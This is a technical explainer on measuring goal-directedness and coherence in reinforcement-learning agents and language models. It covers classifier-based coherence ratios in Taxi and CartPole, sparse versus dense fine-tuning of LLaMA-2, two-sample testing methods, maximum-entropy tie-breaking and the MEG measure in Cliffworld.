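The April researchers also tried CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. They trained a small network for each policy, all with the same structure, and built a graph network to classify these networks.

The attempt failed because of the reward functions. The four numbers vary continuously, so the agent practically never reaches exactly the same state twice and can't return to a good one. If every state has its own independent random reward, the reward of one state also provides no information about the rewards of nearby states. The researchers found that UUS, applied directly, also amounted to a random reward for each state, which made it indistinguishable from URS.

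They suggested dividing the continuous range into cells and giving each cell a reward, but they didn't try it. Ten intervals for each of the four numbers give 10,000 cells, and 20 give 160,000. Larger cells make the table smaller, but they mix states in which the same push has different results, so the environment is no longer a deterministic MDP. Cell size also determines how long the agent can stay with one reward. The sampled goals then depend on a grid unrelated to the task.

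Wentworth's test also fails when states never repeat. One example, from discussion of the test, is a language model whose state is the text so far and whose actions each add a token (a word or part of a word). The possible texts form a tree, so the model can never return to an earlier text, and only one path leads to each text. Every deterministic policy in such a tree is coherent by Wentworth's definition. If each finished text has a value of (1/2)^m, where m is the number of its tokens that the policy would not have chosen, then following the policy keeps the achievable value unchanged, and any other token halves it. The policy is therefore optimal for these values, even if it writes nonsense. A useful test would have to describe states more coarsely, for instance by what the text means, so that different texts can count as the same state.

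### A language model trained on fewer tokens

For their last experiment, Xu and Rivera used LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model that Meta released in 2023. They hoped eventually to find out whether common training methods produce goal-directed systems. They speculated that pre-training resembles a very dense reward because it corrects a model at every token, and that it may therefore produce capable models without goals of their own.

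They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. The data came from two collections of school mathematics problems, GSM8K and Orca-Math. In the dense version, the loss covered every token of the text. In the sparse versions, it covered only one or ten randomly chosen tokens per text. Xu and Rivera then recorded the activations, the internal numbers that a network computes as it processes text, and trained a classifier to tell from them whether a model had been through dense or sparse training. (Part of their description refers to the last tokens instead of random ones. That would be a different experiment, since the end of a solution usually contains the answer.)

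The classifier, trained on activations from GSM8K models, also worked on Orca-Math, a dataset it had not seen. As expected, it rated the one-token version sparsest, then the ten-token version, then the dense one. A second classifier, trained only on ten-token and dense models, rated one-token models as sparser than the ten-token ones. The separation increased during fine-tuning, and using another random seed changed the results very little. Accuracy for the dense loss was above 70 per cent.

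These results show that the density of the loss leaves a detectable trace in the model. They don't measure a coherence ratio, because the experiment doesn't sample any reward functions. All the models learn to predict the same texts. If the scored token is chosen at random and the dense loss is averaged over the tokens of each text, the one-token loss equals the dense loss on average. Both kinds of training then push the model in the same direction on average, but sparse training is noisier and uses only one token of a 200-token text. The language-model classifier may have learned to recognise this noisier or less complete training. In an MDP, by contrast, sparse and dense reward functions generally have different optimal policies.

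Xu and Rivera similarly warn that their classifiers may have overfitted to the inductive biases of fine-tuning in general, and they recommend including models trained with other settings and on more datasets. They showed that the classifier carries over between two datasets, but not between different kinds of model.

They also applied the one-token classifier to a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers where a person or another system has marked the better one. The classifier correctly labelled the model as sparse about 66 per cent of the time, a result that Xu and Rivera call tentative. All the examples in this test had the same correct label, so a classifier that tends to label anything unfamiliar as sparse would also do well. Testing the classifier on a model trained densely on the same preference data would show whether it has this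 tendency.

It isn't clear that DPO should count as sparse. Xu and Rivera call it sparse because it makes only one correction per text, but the loss for that correction includes the probability of every token in both answers, so the correction affects all of them, unlike in the one-token version. In April the researchers had guessed almost the opposite. They expected that DPO models would not look very coherent, because DPO updates the model directly on preferences without a separate reward function. They also guessed that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback would look more like URS than UUS, since rewards used in practice are usually not sparse. The language-model experiment can't settle these guesses, because it didn't independently measure whether the sparsely trained models behaved as if they had goals.

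Later research has studied goals in language models in other ways. The 2026 grid experiments described earlier gave language-model agents a known target and measured how well they reached it. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) studies models that generate one step at a time and that we turn into policies by conditioning on a good outcome instead of searching for the best policy. One example is a small tree of choices with a reward at the end of each branch and a uniform prior over actions.

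A similar tree shows how such a policy can be inconsistent. Suppose going up leads to a fork with one winning and one losing branch, while going down wins with probability 3/4. If all actions are equally likely beforehand, going up wins half of the time. Conditioning on a win then makes the model go down with probability 0.75/(0.5 + 0.75), or 60 per cent. But the same conditioning at the fork would always select the winning branch, so going up would always win. The first choice wrongly assumes that the model would choose at random at the fork. We can detect this inconsistency from the model's probabilities without drawing random reward functions, but we need to know which outcome counts as a win.

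## How to detect and reduce the loss of uniformity

Taxi is small enough to solve exactly, so an experimenter can measure how much Q-learning distorts URS there before relying on trained samples in larger environments. With a discount rate of 0.99, value iteration takes about 2,300 sweeps through the 3,000 table entries to reduce an initial error of 100 to below 10^−8. That is about seven million simple updates per reward function, compared with at most two million in each of Xu and Rivera's training runs.

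The procedure below combines a published statistical test with steps that are inferences from the biases described so far.

1. Draw a few thousand reward functions by URS. For each one, draw a policy evenly from the exact optimal set, and train a Q-table on the same rewards. (Inference.)
2. Check each trained policy against the exact Q\*-values. (Inference.)
3. Train a classifier to separate the exact policies from the trained ones, and measure its accuracy on reward functions it has not seen. (Published test, new application.)
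4. Run a placebo, in which both classes have the same reward distribution but different training settings. (Inference.)
5. Train the USS/URS classifier on policies from some learning algorithms and test it on policies from another. (Inference, though Xu and Rivera recommend more varied training data for their language-model classifiers.)
6. Change the training procedure to reduce whatever bias appears, and repeat the tests. (Inference.)

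### Comparing trained policies with exact ones

Step 2 needs no classifier. The experimenter counts how many trained policies contain a suboptimal action, which shows how often training fails. Among the remaining policies, each of k tied actions should appear in about 1/k of the cases, and any other pattern shows an uneven choice among the optimal actions. In Taxi, it makes sense to separately count the 96 rows that training never reaches, since they could otherwise hide the results from the other rows.

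A classifier can also find patterns that involve many states at once. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* traces this way of comparing two samples to Jerome Friedman in 2004, and *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets out the usual steps. The experimenter shuffles the labelled items, trains a classifier on some and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both samples come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to one half.

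The accuracy needed to distinguish a classifier from chance depends on the number of test items, n. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that accuracy under chance approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 20 test policies, as in the Taxi studies, the standard deviation is 11 percentage points, and a classifier must get at least 15 right for its accuracy to be significant at the 5 per cent level. With 2,000 test policies, 52 per cent accuracy is enough. *Synthesis parameter effect detection using quantitative representations and high dimensional distribution distances* (2023) gives a stricter rule, under which the confidence intervals for chance and for the classifier must not overlap. This requires about 92 test policies for an accuracy of 70 per cent, 380 for 60 per cent and 1,530 for 55 per cent.

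Accuracy counts a correct answer the same whether the classifier gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the probabilities instead, which makes the test approximately a likelihood-ratio test and avoids this loss of information in large samples.

The classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on the bias. The best possible classifier is right with probability 1/2 + D/2, where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two samplers assign to the same set of policies. In the two-state environment with rewards on transitions, URS after one round of training still coincides with UPS, so D is 0.22 and the best accuracy is again 61 per cent. An accuracy near one half may only mean that the classifier is weak. The experimenter can check this by testing it on a deliberately biased sample, such as exact policies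 with all ties going to the first action. If the classifier misses that bias, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that they are absent.

Whether the classifier should receive the reward function as input depends on the purpose. Suppose a programming error reverses the sign of every reward during training, so that each run returns the worst policy for its reward function. Since U[−1, 1] is symmetric around zero, the reversed rewards have the same distribution as the originals, and the trained policies together still follow exact URS. A classifier that receives only policies will perform at chance, which is the correct result for the coherence ratio because that ratio depends only on how often each policy appears overall. A classifier that also receives the rewards would easily detect the error.

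*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) develops a classifier test for comparisons of this second kind. If the conditions (here, the reward functions) have different distributions in the two samples, the method reweights one sample to match the other. Using the same reward functions for both samples makes the weights unnecessary. But the two policies for each reward function are then dependent, so both must go into the training set or both into the test set. To find the accuracy expected by chance, the experimenter can repeat the test many times, each time swapping the labels within randomly chosen pairs.

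### Placebos and held-out algorithms

Exact samples are unavailable in larger environments, but a placebo test is still possible. For example, both classes could use policies trained on URS rewards, with 1,000 training episodes for one class and 10,000 for the other. If a classifier separates these classes about as well as it separates learned USS from learned URS, the original result may be due to training alone.

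In the two-state environment, the best classifier separates exact URS from the exact distribution for a single rewarded transition with 59 per cent accuracy. It separates fully trained URS from URS after one round of training with 61 per cent accuracy. A difference in the amount of training can therefore be easier to detect than the difference in goals that the experimenter is looking for.

A second placebo uses identical settings for both classes and changes only the random seeds. Accuracy reliably above chance then indicates a mistake in the experiment, such as choosing classifiers by their loss on the test set.

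To test whether a classifier relies on the biases of Q-learning, the experimenter can hold out a whole algorithm, for example by training the classifier on policies from Q-learning and double Q-learning and testing it on policies from a planner. An ordinary random split can't show this, because the training and test policies both have those biases. If accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent on the planner's policies, most of what the classifier learned was specific to the first two algorithms. Tree search that uses trained Q-tables for its rollouts is a poor choice for the held-out algorithm, because it inherits some of the same biases.

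### When two samples barely overlap

The classifier's output can be converted into a reliable ratio only where both samples contain similar policies. In Taxi, UPS policies leave the cab in place in an average of about 214 of the 400 states where they can act, with a standard deviation of about 10. A URS policy that does so in only ten states is about 20 standard deviations below that average, so no UPS sample of feasible size will contain a similar policy.

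If a classifier makes no mistakes, the data can show that the ratio is large but not how large. With no mistakes on 1,000 test policies, the classifier's true error rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, and a ratio of 10,000 fits this result as well as one of 10^100. The reported figure depends on how the experimenter trained the classifier. For instance, if the two samples are perfectly separable, the weights in logistic regression keep growing as long as training continues, and the estimated ratio grows with them.

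Xu and Rivera's remedy is the chain of intermediate samplers described earlier. One could build a longer chain by replacing a tenth of the actions in URS policies with random ones, then two tenths, and so on until the policies are completely random. Neighbouring samples would overlap much more, but the errors in the logarithms of the estimated ratios would add up along the chain.

### Why reweighting fails

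In principle, we could correct learned URS by giving each trained policy the weight

P(π | URS) / P(π | learned URS).

Taxi has 6^500 policies, so practically every policy in a sample appears only once. We therefore can't estimate the probability in the weight's denominator by counting appearances. Weighting also can't recover policies that training never returns.

Knowing the probability of learning each policy wouldn't be enough to correct the bias by reweighting. Suppose two actions tie in each of 400 states, and the learner picks one of them 60 per cent of the time, independently in each state. The bias in each state is mild, but the weights multiply across states and become so unequal that about 12 million trained policies are only as informative as one uniform draw.

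Correcting the policy state by state is much easier. If the exact Q\*-values are known, the experimenter can redraw the action in each state uniformly from those tied for best. Otherwise, the experimenter could treat actions as tied if their learned values are within some tolerance δ of the highest in that state. This removes the learner's bias among these actions, but it also lets in inferior ones, and the resulting losses accumulate over time. Even if the learned values are perfectly accurate, the resulting policy can fall short of the optimum by up to δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ for the discount rate used in Taxi.

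### Changing the training procedure

Several changes reduce particular biases before the classifier sees the policies.

| Change | Bias it removes | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Small random starting values | the same default action in every unvisited row | unvisited rows are random instead of optimal, and rarely tried actions keep more of their starting values |
| Random choice among equal entries | preference for the first action in exact ties | preferences in ties that rounding or uneven visits have broken |
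| Shuffling the action numbers in each state before training and restoring them afterwards | effects of the numbering | preferences for what an action does, such as staying in place |
| Several algorithms in each class, in equal shares | reliance on traces of a single algorithm | biases that the algorithms share |
| Stopping all runs at the same normalised return | differences in how well the two classes perform | uneven choice among policies with similar returns, and errors in rarely visited states |

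Xu and Rivera partly tried the fourth change when they added tree-search policies to both classes, and the first Taxi study suggested the fifth in hindsight. The other three are inferences from how Q-learning works.

Shuffling the action numbers separately in each state suits tables better than neural networks. A table treats every state independently, so it doesn't matter if action 1 means "north" in one state and "south" in the next. A network generalises between states, and separate shuffles would destroy the regularities it learns from. Using one random numbering for the whole environment in each run preserves those regularities.

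Mixing algorithms doesn't always produce an even sample. If half of the runs in the corridor with a single rewarded cell break ties to the left and half to the right, the mixture matches the ideal exactly, because each reward function leaves at most one state with a tie. If two states have ties, the same mixture returns only left/left and right/right and misses the other two optimal policies.

The normalised return measures how far a policy has come from random behaviour towards the optimum:

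(return of the policy − return of random actions) / (best return − return of random actions).

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar scale, but replaces the optimum with the best performance the agent's own capabilities allow. For the two-state reward function used earlier (0.4 for staying in A, 0.8 for staying in B and nothing for switching), random actions earn 3 on average, stay/stay earns 6, and the best policy earns 7.6, so stay/stay has a normalised return of 65 per cent. Runs that stop at 60 per cent still produce only this policy, as early stopping did before, so matching the returns doesn't make the distributions of policies the same.

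If the experimenter matches runs by discarding those that fall short, the remaining reward functions will mainly be ones that are easy to learn, so the sample of goals will no longer be URS. Training those runs for longer avoids this. If the only reward is a penalty, random actions may do almost as well as the best policy, which makes the normalised return unstable.

### Weighting all policies by performance

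The researchers who proposed the coherence ratio also mentioned a way to avoid drawing from the optimal set. For each reward function, one could sample from all policies and give better ones more weight. They didn't specify the weights, but a natural choice is

P(π | R) = exp(β J(π)) / sum over π′ of exp(β J(π′)),

where J(π) is the policy's expected return for R and β sets how much performance matters. Policies with equal returns get exactly equal probabilities, so no tie-breaking rule is necessary. For the two-state reward function above, with either starting state equally likely, the probabilities are:

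| Policy | Return | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| switch/stay | 7.6 | 25% | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| stay/stay | 6.0 | 25% | 28% | 16% | 0 |
| stay/switch | 3.8 | 25% | 23% | 2% | 0 |
| switch/switch | 0 | 25% | 16% | 0.04% | 0 |

When β is zero, this is UPS. As β grows, it approaches uniform sampling from the optimal set, if the agent can start in any state. Intermediate values of β could provide the overlapping samples needed for a chain of classifiers.

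The weighting changes what the coherence ratio measures. A policy can score well by being good for many reward functions without being optimal for any. The width of the reward range now matters, because doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling β. The start states also matter, because the agent's action in a state it never reaches doesn't affect the return. All actions in such a state are therefore equally likely, as under UPS, which would make the 96 unused rows in Taxi harmless.

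The right value of β isn't obvious and depends on the size of the environment. Suppose each wrong action reduces the return by one unit, independently of the others. To draw the fully optimal policy half of the time, we need a β of about 3.7 for ten states and four actions, and about 8.2 for Taxi's 500 states and six actions. In real environments, some mistakes barely reduce the return, so policies sampled with a moderate β will contain many of them.

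The Metropolis algorithm, a standard sampling method, can sample from this distribution without Q-learning. It starts from any policy and repeatedly proposes changing the action in one random state. It accepts every change that doesn't lower the return, and accepts a change that lowers it by d with probability exp(−βd). If every state is a possible start, some single change always improves a policy that isn't optimal, so the sampler can't get permanently stuck at a suboptimal one. It can also move between any two optimal policies by changing one tied action at a time, but this may take many steps. Each step requires the return of the proposed policy. In large environments, that means estimating it from simulations, which reintroduces errors.

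### How maximum-entropy learning treats ties

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning applies a similar idea to actions instead of whole policies. It adds a bonus for acting randomly to the agent's usual reward, and a temperature τ sets the size of this bonus. The resulting policy takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q includes future bonuses. The experimenter can get a deterministic policy for the coherence classifier by drawing one action for each state and keeping it.

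As τ approaches zero, this method does not necessarily choose evenly among tied actions. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in an environment with three states and two actions. Both actions are optimal in one of the states, but the learned policy settles on just one action there.

In a simple example, an agent goes left or right and then stays in the room it enters. Both actions in the left room earn 1 per step, while in the right room one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Going left and going right are equally good, but after going left the agent can act randomly forever without losing reward. If γ is 0.9, this adds 9τ log 2 to the value of going left at the start. The policy divides this advantage by τ, so the preference for left doesn't disappear as τ shrinks. The agent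 ends up going left 512 times as often as right, whereas an even draw from the optimal set would choose each half of the time.

Like maximisation bias, this preference could mislead a coherence classifier, because it resembles keeping options open.

Jhaveri and colleagues fix the problem by using two temperatures. They calculate the Q-values with a temperature σ that shrinks faster than τ, for instance σ = τ², and use τ only for choosing actions. In the example, this reduces the preference for left from 512 to about 1.9 at τ = 0.1 and to about 1.06 at τ = 0.01. They prove that, with a finite set of actions and a uniform reference policy, the limiting policy gives equal probability to all optimal actions in every state. Drawing one action per state from that policy is the second draw of URS.

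The method also approached the even choice with learned Q-values in the three-state environment. But the theorem doesn't establish how small the temperatures must be for a given accuracy, and rounding errors can matter when the temperatures are very small. In a large environment, learning errors also have to stay well below τ, or they will determine how ties are broken.

### Measuring a policy without sampling others

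Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) avoids the need for a sample of trained policies. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define it as how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random choice does. For a known goal U in an MDP, the score is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ sum over decisions of ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/|A|) ) ],

where the expectation E is over the states and actions that occur when the agent follows π. The model π_β is the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility, and β sets how competent it is. Trying all values of β means that an agent doesn't have to be optimal to count as goal-directed.

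For example, a mouse chooses between left and right and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model predicts that move with probability 0.8, which gives an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

Like the logarithm of the coherence ratio, MEG compares a goal-based explanation with uniform random choice. But the ratio averages over many goals, while MEG uses the goal or set of goals that the experimenter specifies and, for a set, takes the highest score. Ties lower the score because the model spreads its probability over the tied actions, so always picking the same one of two equally good actions doesn't raise an agent's score. The worst possible agent scores as highly as the best possible one,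 though MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for agents that do worse than random.

To compute the score for a known goal, their algorithm starts with some β and finds π_β by a version of value iteration. It raises β if the observed policy earns more than the model and lowers it if the policy earns less, and repeats this until the two match. (Their proof describes the model for a perfectly competent agent as choosing evenly among the best actions. This is correct for a single decision, but the example with two rooms shows that it can fail for a sequence of them. The definition itself doesn't depend on it.)

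If the goal is unknown, the algorithm also adjusts the utility function, which can be a neural network. It may then stop at a goal that isn't the best explanation, so the result is only a lower bound.

### Results in Cliffworld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in Cliffworld, a four-by-ten grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it upwards. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, -10 for each cliff square and -1 for every other square.

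In one experiment they extended the goal from one square to four and measured optimal policies.

| Length of goal | Score for the known reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The paper attributes the fall in the known-reward scores to the task becoming easier, since success is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies succeed. The score does rise slightly from three squares to four. The scores for the best goal found stay high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that includes only those squares predicts its path better. With one goal square, the search found a goal that scored lower than the true reward, which shows why its results are only lower bounds.

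In the other experiment, they replaced a share ε of the agent's actions with random ones. At ε = 0.1 the score was 2.4 for the known reward and 26.1 for the best goal found, and at ε = 0.5 the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. Even at ε = 0.1, the score for the known reward was far below the 37.8 that an optimal policy for a single goal square scored. This is probably because mistakes that lose more reward are less likely in MEG's model, so an agent that errs equally often everywhere, even next to a cliff, doesn't fit it well.

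### What MEG requires instead

MEG doesn't need a sample of policies, but the experimenter must be able to run different policies in the environment, because recorded behaviour alone isn't enough. Finding π_β may also be intractable in large environments. If the experimenter approximates it with a learning algorithm, training bias can return through the model.

The choice of variables matters as much as the placement of rewards does for URS. If goals can refer to the agent's actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that every policy is optimal for some reward on transitions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little value in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. If the experimenter leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score can be misleadingly low.

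MEG also counts only the states the agent visits. Two policies that differ only in their first action can end up in different parts of the environment and receive very different scores. The Taxi classifiers have the opposite problem, since they also use states the agent never reaches.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* adds that the measure can't determine which of several similar goals an agent has, such as winning a tennis match or winning it by a certain margin. The Cliffworld result supports this objection, because a narrow goal near the agent explained its behaviour better than the goal its policy was optimal for. The paper raises the same objection to Xu and Rivera's classifiers, which learn from examples of goal-directed systems and may not generalise to other systems.

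It also argues that MEG becomes intractable when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to predict what the other will do, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An experimenter could hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the environment, but the score would then leave out how that mouse might react.

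MEG does not seem to have been applied to a larger system yet. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* instead compares a model's performance on a composite task with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. In one task, the model builds a tower from blocks. A model that is bad at measuring the blocks can fail to build the best tower and still get the full score for goal-directedness, as long as it does its best with the skills it has. This approach needs neither random reward functions nor a sample of optimal policies, but the experimenter has to give the model its goal and measure the relevant capabilities separately.
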